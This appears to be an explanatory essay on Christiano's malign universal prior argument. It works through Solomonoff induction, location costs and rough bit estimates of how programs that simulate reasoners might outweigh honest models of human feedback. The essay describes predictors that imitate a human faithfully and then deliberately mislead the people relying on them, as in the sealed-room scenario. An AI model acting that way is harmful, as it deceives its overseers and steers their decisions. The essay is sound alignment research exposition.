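# Hostile simulated reasoners in universal priors used to learn from human feedback

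## Predicting human feedback with a universal prior

A universal prior, often called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964, is a probability distribution over sequences of data. Every computer program that outputs the data counts as a possible explanation of it, and shorter programs carry more weight. Conditioning the distribution on the data seen so far gives predictions of what comes next, which is called Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run it exactly, but theorists use it as an idealised picture of learning because it assumes very little about where the data come from and still learns to predict any source that a computer could simulate.

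Such a predictor could help researchers who want AI systems to act on human wishes. Much of what a machine would need to know about those wishes can be expressed as predictions of what a person would say about a plan, or whether they would approve of an action. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior may be dangerous for this purpose, because much of its weight may go to programs that simulate whole worlds of intelligent beings, who predict the human correctly for a while and then make wrong predictions on purpose. The debate about his argument consists almost entirely of reasoning and theorems, and most of the numbers in it are guesses.

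Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which people build a predictor on the universal prior and feed it bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a human who sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year, and the earlier bits hold enough information to infer this. The human's answer will enter the predictor as data when the year is over, but the people outside ask the predictor for the answer at the start and act on its output. Taylor concedes that this is probably a poor way to use a predictor, but it makes a good illustration because an important decision depends on a prediction that nobody can check for a year.

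### The prior and the posterior

Fix a universal machine, that is, a programming language in which one can write any program at all. Let the machine read its program as a string of bits from left to right and write output bits that it never erases. Now feed it coin flips. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ): one in 1,024 for a program of 10 bits, one in 2,048 for a program of 11. The universal prior of a data string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

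M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts a program once, when it has produced x, and does not count its longer continuations. This keeps the total weight at 1 or below.

Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, describes the universal prior as a change in what we assume to be random. If every history of the world were equally likely, the past would carry no information about the future and learning would be impossible. The universal prior instead spreads probability evenly over descriptions of histories. This makes regular histories far more likely than irregular ones, because short programs can print them.

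Learning consists of striking programs out. Once the data x are in, every program whose output conflicts with x drops out, and the others keep their weights. Dividing by M(x) makes the surviving weights add up to one again, and these rescaled weights are the posterior. The probability that the next bit is b is the share of surviving weight on programs that print b next:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

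People don't always give the same answer, so a model of a human often has to give probabilities, and the formula can be extended to allow this. Let each hypothesis ν be a program that assigns probabilities to data, with prior weight w(ν). Then M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), the posterior weight of ν is w(ν) ν(x) / M(x), and the prediction is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. Lang proves that this mixture is exactly the coin-flip distribution if w(ν) is the chance that random code encodes ν. Under that definition, a hypothesis can gain weight from one short program or from many longer ones. The second route matters for predicting humans because many different programs predict the same human, as Mark Xu notes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

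In a toy example, suppose a human has answered five yes-or-no questions with 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and that only three programs exist. Program A always prints yes. Program B repeats the pattern yes, yes, no. Program C prints yes once, then alternates between yes and no.

| Program | Length | First five outputs | Prior weight | Share at the start | Share after three labels | Share after five labels |
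|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1/1,024 | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 bits | 1 1 0 1 1 | 1/4,096 | 20% | 89% | 0 |
| C | 15 bits | 1 1 0 1 0 | 1/32,768 | 2% | 11% | 100% |

All three programs agree on the first two labels, so the predictor gets them right with certainty. On the third, only program A predicts yes, so the predictor gives yes a probability of 78%. The human says no, which eliminates A. B and C fit the data equally well so far, but B has eight times the weight of C because it is three bits shorter. Both predict the fourth label correctly. B gets the fifth wrong, which leaves only C, the correct program. The predictor has made two mistakes by this point and makes no more.

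### How many mistakes the predictor can make

The three programs began with a total weight of 41, in units of 1/32,768, which fell to 9 after the first mistake and 1 after the second. In general, the predictor outputs whichever bit carries more weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the data, ℓ bits long, always keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ). Since the total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−ℓ), the predictor makes at most ℓ mistakes, however long the sequence runs. For a 1,000-bit program, that means at most 1,000 mistakes. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this argument, along with a more general theorem that implies a slightly looser bound of about 1.4 mistakes per bit.

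People aren't that regular. For a source with some randomness in it, the fair comparison is with an ideal forecaster who knows the true probabilities from the beginning and still misses now and then. Write K for the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities and E for the number of mistakes the ideal forecaster expects to make. Leike's bound on the expected number of *additional* mistakes is

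K ln 4 + √(2 E K ln 16).

If K is 1,000 bits and the human is so erratic that even the ideal forecaster mispredicts 10,000 answers, the bound allows about 8,800 more mistakes. The square root matters only for labels that are close to coin flips. Leike shows that if the true probability of every label is at least ε away from one half, the expected number of additional mistakes is at most K ln 2 / ε, no matter how many labels arrive.

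The bound limits how many mistakes the predictor makes but not when it makes them. Leike points out that, for a computable sequence, the probability assigned to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. This gap matters to the people outside the sealed room because they care about one answer, and a guarantee of at most 1,000 mistakes over all time still allows a mistake on that answer.

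The theorems also assume realizability, meaning that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses with positive weight. Leike considers this a weak assumption when the hypotheses include all computable sources. For the sealed room, it means that some program, however long, produces the human's answers with the right probabilities. The prior can still predict well in some cases where the assumption fails. For example, no program gives exactly the right probabilities for a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, but the prior predicts such a coin well because it includes coins of every rational bias, some of which are arbitrarily close to the true bias.

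Prediction is harder when the predictor is part of the world it predicts. If the human could read the prediction, the program that generates the human's answers would have to contain the predictor. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the true source of the answers would fall outside the hypothesis class. Taylor seals the room, which blocks the most direct way for the prediction to affect the answers. Leike sets the problem aside by keeping the agent and environment separate throughout, and describes decision theory without that separation as underdeveloped.

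### Predicting an answer and inferring an objective

Here, a feedback model is a program that outputs the labels, choices or words a human gives. The simplest way to use one is to substitute its output for the human's answer. In the sealed room, for example, the people outside take the model's prediction as what the human would say. A learner can use the same method before each action to predict whether a human would approve.

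A learner can also treat the human's words as evidence of what the human wants and then pursue that. Each hypothesis now has two parts, an objective and a rule for how a person with that objective speaks and chooses, mistakes included. Its weight depends on the combined length of both parts, and the posterior concentrates on pairs that reproduce the record. Suppose the human spends the year in the room choosing between pairs of policies. This learner would look for an objective that, combined with ordinary human habits of reasoning and error, yields these choices, and would then make its own plans to serve that objective, whereas a learner that predicts would forecast the next choice. The choices do not determine how to separate the objective from the habits, and the shortest program that reproduces them need not contain anything recognisable as an objective.

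Inferring an objective does not avoid the problem of a bad feedback model. In the comments under Taylor's post, one participant considered inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) from the behaviour of a "teacher". But they noted that whoever can distort the predictions about the teacher can also distort the utility function. A reply agreed that the method only moves the problem to another level. If anything, the damage is wider, since a wrong objective affects every plan that serves it rather than a single answer.

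### Finding the human in the program's world

Programs A, B and C print answers directly. A program that simulates a physical world, even one containing the sealed room and the human in perfect detail, also needs an instruction for finding the answers in that world and turning them into bits. This instruction is the bridge rule, and its length in bits is the location cost.

Marcus Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) argues that a physical theory that describes the universe perfectly may still be "a theory of nothing", because it predicts no observation until one adds where the observer is. For example, a very short program can print every 40-bit string, including whatever 40-bit answer the human will give in a year's time. But specifying which of the 2^40 strings to read takes 40 bits, the length of the answer itself. Hutter therefore looks for the theory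 that minimises the length of the world's description plus the length of the observer's localisation. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adopts this rule for its own account of intelligent agents. Lang gives the same reply to readers who wonder how Solomonoff induction could apply to someone who sees only a small part of the universe, by saying that the hypothesis describes both the universe and one's place in space and time.

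Picking one item out of N, with no reason to favour any, takes log₂ N bits. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so locating the sealed room to within a cubic metre takes about 268 bits. Specifying one second out of the roughly 4 × 10^17 since the Big Bang takes another 59, for a total of about 327 bits. This total excludes the instructions for which marks inside that cubic metre count as the answer and how to convert them to ones and zeros. It is a rough estimate that uses crude coordinates. A rule that picked out the room by some unusual feature might need fewer bits, and a universe much larger than its observable part would require more. Each bit halves the weight of the hypothesis, so 327 bits multiply it by 2^(−327). The same bits enter the error bound, because ℓ is the length of the whole program, including the bridge rule.

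Hypotheses can differ in how much code they need to locate their answers in the worlds they simulate. If two programs simulate equally simple worlds and have printed the same answers so far, the one whose answers are in a more easily specified place will carry more weight.

### The choice of machine, and limits on length and time

The universal prior has one free parameter, the universal machine on which program length is measured. Someone could choose a machine with a special 3-bit code for program C. C would then outweigh A by 128 to one, and the predictor would get all five labels right. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running one fixed program, so changing the machine shifts program lengths by at most a constant. Leike warns that this constant can be large enough to rule out guarantees for finite data that hold for every machine, although even a terrible choice succeeds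 in the long run. The prior is also incomputable, because checking whether a program belongs in the sum may require waiting for output that never comes. One can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when its output matches, so that the estimate rises towards M(x) from below, but Lang notes that it is not always possible to know how close the estimate is.

A version with limits on length and running time avoids the second difficulty. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes one that takes all programs of some fixed length L, treats them as equally likely, and cuts each off after T steps. A program that needs only ℓ bits then occurs once for every way of filling the other L − ℓ bits, so it gets 2^(−ℓ) of the total weight, as before. Running all the programs takes at most 2^L × T steps. According to the commenter, the main properties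 carry over in an adapted form. The error bound holds relative to any predictor that is short and fast enough, and the choice of machine still matters only roughly up to a constant.

In the sealed room, a program that simulates the human's year of thought step by step must finish within T steps. If T is too small, the program is excluded, realizability fails, and the best remaining hypotheses are approximations of the human that take less computation. Leike also discusses the speed prior, which replaces the cut-off with a penalty that grows with running time and, unlike the universal prior, is computable. Even the version with a cut-off is impractical to compute for any interesting L, and for neural networks, Lang offers only an analogy with Solomonoff induction.

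### Christiano's hazards of 2011

The worry about hostile reasoners grew out of attempts to define a human being mathematically. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications*, published on his blog Ordinary Ideas on 15 December 2011, discusses defining a person by the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), which he put out four months later, shows why anyone would want such a definition. It set out to give an AI system a precisely specified goal without listing what is good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the scheme as making a mathematical model of a single human brain, specifying an environment in which the brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good, and defining the goal as whatever utility function the brain arrives at. The setup is like the sealed room, except that the reflection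 lasts centuries instead of a year and no real human will ever come out to confirm the answer. Christiano did not think the scheme solved the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

A machine-written abstract of the 2011 post, in an online bibliography, lists several hazards. One is that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour is essentially a description of the whole universe, and finding it teaches nothing about that human in particular. Rough numbers for the sealed room support this. Pointing to the human inside a simulated universe took about 327 bits. Describing the human's brain directly would mean writing out memories and habits that the simulated universe generates by itself. Even at one bit for each of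 the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, that would take a hundred trillion bits. Much of that would no doubt compress, but it would have to compress enormously to be as short as the description that uses the simulated universe.

The abstract also describes hazards from agents that run their own simulations. An agent with far greater resources may simulate the human and the surrounding experiment, and so learn in advance what the human will say. If it can also alter the human's surroundings, it can determine the result of the experiment without the human noticing. Another hazard involves what the abstract calls a "temporally deep architecture (TDT)" agent. The abbreviation suggests that the software garbled "timeless decision theory", an account of rational choice on which an agent reasons as if it were deciding the output of every simulation and prediction of itself. Such an agent may work out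 that others are trying to infer its behaviour, and may shape what they find. A different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might address individual hazards, but according to the abstract the problems do not look readily solvable in general.

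## How a program that simulates reasoners can come to predict the feedback

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He concluded that once somebody uses the prior for a decision that matters, programs that simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants make up the largest part of it, perhaps by far. Many readers found the post hard to follow. The page *Malign Prior Arguments* on the online forum LessWrong lists ten later posts on the argument, including two with "clarifying" in the title and one whose title begins "Am I confused".

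The argument's one premise is that, for some data, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the data is shorter than a program that produces the data in the obvious way. The obvious way to predict a human is with an honest model, which reproduces the human's behaviour throughout and contains nobody trying to influence the learner. A simulator hypothesis is a program that runs a world whose inhabitants produce the human's data and may later deliberately output something else. The literature calls such hypotheses malign.

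### Why the shortest program may take a detour

A roundabout program can be the shortest one. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* shows how, using an invented programming language called python^10. It works like Python, except that every letter or digit outside a quoted string must appear ten times in a row. Before running a program, the computer deletes any character that breaks this rule and shrinks each run of ten to a single copy. The command `print` therefore takes 50 letters instead of five. But Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as a program, and the rule does not apply to quoted text, so a programmer can write `exec` once, using 40 letters, and put an ordinary Python program between the quotation marks.

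Going through ordinary Python shortens a program that prints "Hello, world!" by one character, from 67 to 66, and a program with 1,000 letters outside quotation marks by nearly 9,000. Almost every program is therefore shortest when written this way. Suppose python^10 had a protection that Python lacks, such as a guarantee that no program can delete files. The shortest program for nearly any task would not have that protection, because it would run in Python.

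In Christiano's argument, the universal machine corresponds to python^10 and a simulated world to Python. If a person is easier to describe by way of another world than directly in the machine's own language, the shortest program that predicts the person may do so by simulating that world and its inhabitants.

Xu lists four programs that would predict what a person types next:

- Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, and check what gets typed.
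- Simulate the whole Earth, and check what that person types.
- Simulate the whole universe from the beginning of time, and check what that person types.
- Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

The third program is probably shorter than the first two, because the universe had a simpler beginning than the Earth or a human brain, and this should save more bits than the longer bridge rule adds. Its enormous running time doesn't make it longer, since a loop that repeats 10^1000 times is shorter to write than one that repeats 48,203,917,556,120 times.

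A program that simulates a different universe can be even shorter. That universe may have simpler laws than ours, and its inhabitants may report their findings in a place that is easier to specify than a keyboard on Earth. However, the program gets less weight because the inhabitants may not simulate this particular person. Xu compares the case where the route through another universe is still favored to `exec`.

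### The steps of the argument

Christiano's argument describes how the detour through another universe would come about.

1. A short program runs a simple world. It needs only the world's laws, a starting state and some way of reading out bits. Christiano expects that a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules, could run a world rich enough for life with only two to four internal states.

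2. Intelligent life arises in that world. The program contains no instructions about life, but it can run for as long as evolution needs. Some of the resulting creatures have goals, and they spread, because control over more of the world helps with almost any goal. Late in the simulation, they determine most of what happens. Christiano calls them consequentialists, meaning that they choose what to do for the effects it will have.

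3. These reasoners learn that what happens in their world counts in someone's prior. They work out their own physics and find that some programming language can express it very briefly. A universal prior that uses this language must give their world noticeable weight. Nobody has to send them a message about it. They can also simulate other civilisations to see which languages people tend to use when they define such priors.

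4. They look for places in their world that a short bridge rule would pick out. If the world is a grid that began with one live cell, "read that cell" is a cheap rule. Xu gives an expensive one for our own universe: from the year 2100, output 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and 0 otherwise. Humans could control that output, but a rule this complicated has very little weight. The reasoners can use many cheap channels at once. They arrive late in their world's history, so the rules that matter to them start reading late, which costs little because some enormous numbers are short to write. A rule could also wait for a trigger pattern that would never occur naturally.

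5. They choose whose data to imitate. nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) quotes the passage in which Christiano describes this. The reasoners search the universes they care about for spots where someone is using a universal prior to make an important decision, and especially for spots where that prior puts a lot of weight on the reasoners' own world. They then pick one of these spots at random, favouring the ones that matter most to them. By ignoring every other sequence of data, they put more weight on the sequences that remain, and this gain is the anthropic update.

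6. They broadcast the correct data. They predict what the sensor at the chosen spot will record, probably by simulating the spot, and write those bits on their channels. A program that runs their world and reads one of the channels now prints the same bits as the honest model, so Solomonoff induction keeps both.

7. They give a wrong answer when it pays. Christiano suspects that some reasoners would simply go on predicting accurately. He thinks that most would have some agenda, and would at some point give up weight in the prior in exchange for influence over the people who rely on it.

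Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic who is now partly persuaded, summarises the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. In his version, which he admits is overly compressed, a predictor that gives real credence to being simulated will also expect whoever runs the simulation to interfere.

The inhabitants of a simulated world can influence the prior, even though it is a fixed mathematical object, because the string a program prints depends on everything that happens in the run, including their decisions. For example, if a program simulates a world and reads off a certain row of cells, the string it prints depends on how the inhabitants arrange those cells. Anyone who computes or approximates the prior gets a sum that already includes the inhabitants' choice. The "timeless" agents among Christiano's 2011 hazards reason about their own behaviour in much the same way.

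The same world also appears in many programs, one for each possible bridge rule. Most of these rules read noise, so their programs drop out after a few labels. The few that survive have a bridge rule that happens to read a place where the reasoners are writing the right data. The reasoners never find out which programs those are. In a later retelling of the argument, Christiano imagines a civilisation that writes its message in many physical forms, including a huge number of cameras and an enormous structure, and continues indefinitely without learning whether it works.

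The reasoners' choices also reduce the prior weight of the hypothesis that their world is imitating a particular target. The universal machine reads coin flips, and flips beyond those that specify the world can supply whatever randomness the world contains. If the reasoners choose one of N equally attractive targets at random, they choose each target in a fraction 1/N of the possible continuations of the flips. The hypothesis that this world is imitating a given target therefore has 1/N of the world's weight, a penalty of log₂ N bits. Christiano accounts for the willingness to try in the same way. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a civilisation attempts any of this, the penalty is 10 bits, and if it decides by lottery to try with a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 7 bits.

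### How short such a program could be

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate the length of a program that contains reasoners. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each tick, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules can produce moving shapes, machines that fire streams of them, and patterns that can carry out any computation. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have worked on the Game of Life for years, so the length of a program that runs it is easier to estimate than for most worlds.

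| Part of the program | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 6 bytes | The shortest of four known programs, which take 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes depending on the language |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | One bit for each cell in a block of 8 by 8 |
| Sampling rule | 2 bytes | Read one easily specified cell every so many ticks, where the interval is a large number with a short description |

This adds up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu acknowledges that all of it is guesswork and gives a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. A world at the short end of that range has 2^7,920 times the weight of one at the long end.

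The figure for the starting pattern is the hardest to defend. Xu supports it by noting that some patterns of 10 live cells grow forever and that, in a variant called HighLife, a pattern of 12 cells copies itself. Growing and copying are much simpler than intelligence, and nobody has produced anything intelligent in the Game of Life from a pattern of any size. The estimate assumes that at least one of the 2^64 ways to fill an 8-by-8 block eventually leads to minds.

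The figure for the length of the rules has a different weakness, because it comes from whichever language gives the Game of Life the shortest description. Xu defends this by arguing that the reasoners can concentrate on predictors whose universal machine happens to suit their world. That may be a good strategy for them, but anyone who has already chosen a machine needs to know how long the rules are on that machine, and they could be much longer.

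The 16 bytes also leave out the sealed room. They cover a world, its inhabitants and a channel, and specifying the inhabitants' choice of target takes more bytes. The total matters only relative to the length of the honest model.

### Why hostility adds no length

Suppose one predictor copies the human forever, and another copies the human up to some point and then gives wrong answers. The second seems to need all the code of the first plus an instruction to switch. If so, it would be longer, and predictors that turn hostile would always have less weight than honest ones.

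A predictor that is honest at first and later switches to opposite answers has less weight than the honest predictor if the switch is part of its code. Suppose a programmer adds the line "after label number 734,206, give the opposite answer". Picking out one label in a million takes about 20 bits, so this predictor has roughly a millionth of the honest one's weight, and less once we count the code for giving the opposite answer.

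The code of a simulator hypothesis consists of a world's laws, the world's starting state and a bridge rule, with no line that specifies hostility. Xu argues that the hostility is a plan made by the world's inhabitants, who have worked out for themselves that they can gain influence by first predicting well. Similarly, a detailed simulation of the Earth would include embezzlers who keep honest accounts for twenty years before stealing the money, though no line of the program would be about theft. The reasoners predict accurately so that their program survives until there is a decision worth influencing, and then make deliberate errors to influence it.

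The program still loses prior weight for the chance that its inhabitants don't adopt this plan, and for their choice of target. A more careful version of the objection is that the reasoners might need as many bits to pick out the human's data as the honest model does. Christiano answers that the program doesn't have to contain a description of the data. The reasoners choose from the sequences they want to influence, and there are far fewer of these than there are sequences a similar sensor could have recorded. He thinks the honest model is at a disadvantage here, since a camera that guides an important decision is no simpler to locate than any other object on Earth. The size of this disadvantage determines which kind of program has more weight.

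### The sealed room, step by step

Suppose the sensor has recorded a million bits of the human's answers to small questions before the door closes. The people outside now want the human to spend the year writing a computer program that they plan to run. Xu uses "what program should be written and executed next?" as a contrived example of a decision that beings elsewhere would want to manipulate.

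The prior includes a program that runs a simple world, where reasoners have simulated this laboratory and know how the people there will use the prediction. The reasoners write the million recorded bits exactly on one of their channels, including the human's typing errors. One wrong bit among these would eliminate their program and gain them nothing, because the people in the laboratory already have the correct bits.

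The first label they change is the first bit of the year's answer that differs from what they want people to read. After that, the channel carries the reasoners' own program, which presumably looks like something the human could have written. Xu suggests that, in the extreme case, running this program would create the reasoners in our universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that the altered bits could also be a manipulative message to the people outside. If the human only approves or rejects a plan, the reasoners control a single bit, which is enough to turn a rejection into an approval.

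Simulator hypotheses and the honest model gave the same answers on all the earlier data, so the people outside have seen no mistakes that would warn them. They read the text, find it plausible and run the program that afternoon. A year later, the human gives a different answer. The people enter it as data, which rules out every hypothesis that predicted the false text, but the reasoners' program has been running all that time.

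How much weight the reasoners need depends on how the people read out a long answer. One way is to draw each bit at random with the predicted probability, treat it as data, and use it to predict the next. This is equivalent to picking one hypothesis with probability equal to its share of the weight and letting it write the whole answer. If hypotheses whose simulated reasoners plan to depart from the human hold 5% of the weight when the answer begins, there is a 5% chance that one of them writes it. Treating the drawn bits as data also keeps the answer coherent, because once the text departs from anything the human would say, the honest model loses most or all of its weight for the remaining bits. The people could instead take the more probable bit every time. The reasoners would then need a majority of the weight at the point where they want to depart from the human, and their weight would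 be split if they wanted to send different messages.

### A utility function built from the prior

The sealed room has two weak safeguards. A person reads the answer before anyone acts on it, and the true answer arrives after a year. Christiano also considers people who build a utility function directly from the universal prior. That case has neither safeguard, and the incentive to interfere is greatest there.

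His own scheme from 2012, in which an AI system's goal is whatever a mathematical model of a human concludes after centuries of simulated reflection, becomes a case of this if its builders obtain the model from a universal prior. The prior is given a record of the real human's behaviour and used to predict everything after it. A simulator hypothesis that matches the record can then determine the whole period of reflection, including the conclusion that the AI system would adopt as its goal, and nobody would have a real answer to compare it with. The reasoners would influence every decision the system ever makes, rather than the single decision they influence in the sealed room, so reasoners who choose their targets by importance would look for builders like these first.

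The danger also depends on how the builders use the prior. If they define the person by the shortest program that fits the record, as in Christiano's 2011 post, a simulator hypothesis one bit shorter than every honest program determines the entire goal. If they instead average over all the programs that fit the record, a single such hypothesis has only twice the weight of the shortest honest program, but the reasoners' goal would still have a large weight in the average.

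*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* describes goals that don't need a human record. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. The post credits Christiano and the philosopher Gary Drescher with ideas that inspired it. One example agent minimises the difference between the prior probabilities of two strings, one for paperclips and one for staples. Another finds the computational descriptions of a brain that correspond to happiness and maximises their prior probability. The post warns that well-meaning people might be tempted to try the happiness goal, and that even a correct implementation would lose many human values.

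Outsiders could interfere with the paperclip example without predicting anyone. Reasoners in a simple world can raise the prior probability of the paperclip string by writing it on the channels that are simplest to specify. The agent would then have to raise the probability of the staple string to close the gap. This would not work in the happiness example, because the outsiders would add the same amount to the score whatever the agent does, leaving its best plan unchanged. To influence that agent, they would have to make the amount they add depend on what it does, which would again require them to predict its behaviour.

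## Comparing the weight of such programs with the weight of an honest model

Programs that contain reasoners can fit everything the sensor has recorded, but they endanger the people outside the sealed room only if they carry enough weight. The ratio to estimate is ε/δ, where ε is the total weight of the simulator hypotheses and δ is the weight of the honest model. Suppose every simulator hypothesis departs from the human in this answer, and the people outside draw the answer at random from the predicted probabilities. A simulated reasoner then writes the answer 99.9% of the time if the ratio is 1,000, and almost never if it is one in a million.

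Nobody can measure the ratio of the two weights, because that would mean searching through all short programs for the ones that contain minds. People who disagree about the ratio instead count the bits each kind of program needs, and they guess most of the numbers.

### What each program has to specify

| | Honest model | Simulator hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A world to run | Our universe's laws and starting conditions | The reasoners' laws and starting conditions |
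| A place to read bits | The sensor in the sealed room | A channel that the reasoners control |
| Choices by the inhabitants | Nothing further | The reasoners decide to try, and pick this sensor's data to imitate |

The simulator hypothesis doesn't need our universe in its code, because the reasoners work out what our universe is like for themselves. But the reasoners could have chosen differently, and a choice with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The two lengths are therefore

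honest model = our universe + location

simulator hypothesis = their world + channel + willingness + target

Willingness is the cost of the chance that the inhabitants attempt this at all, and target is the cost of the chance that they imitate exactly our data. Each bit of difference in length changes the ratio by a factor of two, so for a single simulating world

log₂(ε/δ) = (our universe + location) − (their world + channel + willingness + target).

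Many worlds can contribute to ε, and their weights add up, so the weight of the shortest simulating program understates the total. In the Game of Life estimate of 16 bytes, the starting pattern took up 8 bytes, or 64 bits. If one in 1,000 of the possible starting patterns led to minds, those patterns together would hold a thousandth of the weight of all the patterns, equivalent to only about 10 bits. In a 2016 post, Christiano estimates a total of this kind. Setting aside programs that do nothing interesting, he finds it plausible that reasoners who try to influence the prior hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. That puts world, channel and willingness together at 20 to 30 bits.

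Suppose the reasoners chose their target, a universe and a location in it, at random with the probabilities the prior assigns. Specifying the target would then take as many bits as specifying our universe and the location. The simulator hypothesis would be longer than the honest model by all the bits needed for the world, the channel and the reasoners' willingness, so the honest model would have more weight everywhere. The simulator hypothesis can outweigh the honest model only if specifying the target takes fewer bits than this. Christiano argues that it does, because the reasoners don't choose at random.

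### The anthropic update

Suppose the universe contains 1,024 sensors, all equally easy to locate, and only 8 of them feed a predictor on which an important decision depends. In an honest model, it takes 10 bits to specify any one sensor. Reasoners who want influence choose only among the 8, which takes 3 bits. This 7-bit advantage is the anthropic update, and to gain it the reasoners need to know only that the people they are imitating are worth influencing.

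In general, let f be the share of the prior's weight, over all universes and spots within them, that falls on spots where somebody uses such a predictor for an important decision. Reasoners who sample only from that share give each such spot 1/f times the probability that the prior gave it. Their target costs log₂(1/f) bits less than our universe plus the location. Putting this into the formula cancels our universe and the location, which leaves

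log₂(ε/δ) = log₂(1/f) − (their world + channel + willingness).

The simulators win if the anthropic update saves more bits than it costs to obtain reasoners who will make it.

In 2021, Christiano and Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, who is sceptical of the argument, disagreed about how to write this sum. Cohen counted the bits needed to specify the camera and subtracted the bits that the update saves. Christiano preferred to take the logarithm of the number of predictions that the reasoners want to influence, because he found it awkward to treat a small number as the difference between two giant ones. Both methods give 3 bits in the example with 1,024 sensors. The choice matters in practice because someone using Cohen's method can easily misjudge the small difference between two very large numbers, while someone using Christiano's has to guess how many important predictions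 there are.

Christiano's 2016 post also makes the point in terms of averages. Averaged over all the places where somebody uses the prior for something important, no forecaster can predict the data better than one who knows the true mix of those places. Reasoners who sample from that mix match this forecaster, apart from a one-time penalty for specifying their own world, channel and willingness.

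### An illustrative sum

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives guesses for two parts of the update. Mark Xu supposes that the reasoners would care only about universes whose predictors run on a machine that gives the reasoners' own world a short description. He thinks it reasonable that one in a million to one in a billion universes qualify, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them, which saves another 10, for a total of 30 to 40 bits. He estimated that describing the simulating world and its channel takes 80 to 8,000 bits.

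Xu doesn't subtract one from the other, but the table below does. It also adds 10 bits for willingness, on the assumption that one civilisation in 1,000 tries. The inputs are made up, so the table only illustrates the calculation.

| Bits | Short world | Game of Life guess | Long world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World and channel | 80 | 128 | 8,000 |
| Willingness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Saved by suiting the machine | −30 | −25 | −20 |
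| Saved by importance | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Simulators' extra length so far** | **50** | **103** | **7,980** |
| Saved on location | −297 | −297 | −297 |
| **Simulators' extra length in total** | **−247** | **−194** | **7,683** |

Counting only Xu's two savings, the simulators have less weight than the honest model in every column. Even with the shortest world, their weight is 2^(−50) of the honest model's, or about one part in a quadrillion. If Christiano's total of 20 to 30 bits for world, channel and willingness replaces the first two rows, the simulators' weight ranges from equal to the honest model's to 2^20 times as large, or about a million times.

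The simulators gain an advantage in the row for location. Finding the sealed room by crude coordinates took 327 bits. If the observable universe contains a billion occasions on which somebody relies on a predictor of this kind, the reasoners need only 30 bits to choose one, which saves 297. The billion is arbitrary, but an error of a factor of 1,000 in either direction changes the total by only 10 bits. With this saving, the simulators lead by about 200 bits in two of the three columns. They still lose by thousands in the third, because no plausible saving on location can make up for a world that takes a kilobyte to describe.

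The comparison then depends on whether the honest model needs 327 bits to find the room. Any rule that finds it in fewer bits shortens the honest model and reduces the simulators' advantage in length by the same amount.

The savings in the table also depend on one another. If the people outside the sealed room use a machine on which the Game of Life requires a long program, that world takes more bits to specify, and its inhabitants will probably ignore the room as well. One would have to redo the calculation for whichever world has the shortest program on that machine.

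### Two worlds with the same physics

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed updateless decision theory, gave a different account that doesn't require a simpler universe. Cole Wyeth quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the universe where somebody relies on the universal prior Predictoria, and a universe whose inhabitants want to influence the result Adversaria. For simplicity, Dai assumes that both universes are deterministic, obey the same laws, and differ only in their starting conditions. In his scenario, Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their whole universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each simulation is a full physical replica, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments.

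A program for the real Predictoria consists of the shared laws, Predictoria's starting conditions, and a pointer to the planet. A program for one of the replicas consists of the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions, and a pointer to the replica. The replicas and the nanobots add no length to the program, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions. If the two sets of starting conditions and the two pointers are about equally long, each replica has roughly the same weight as the original, and a trillion replicas together have about a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

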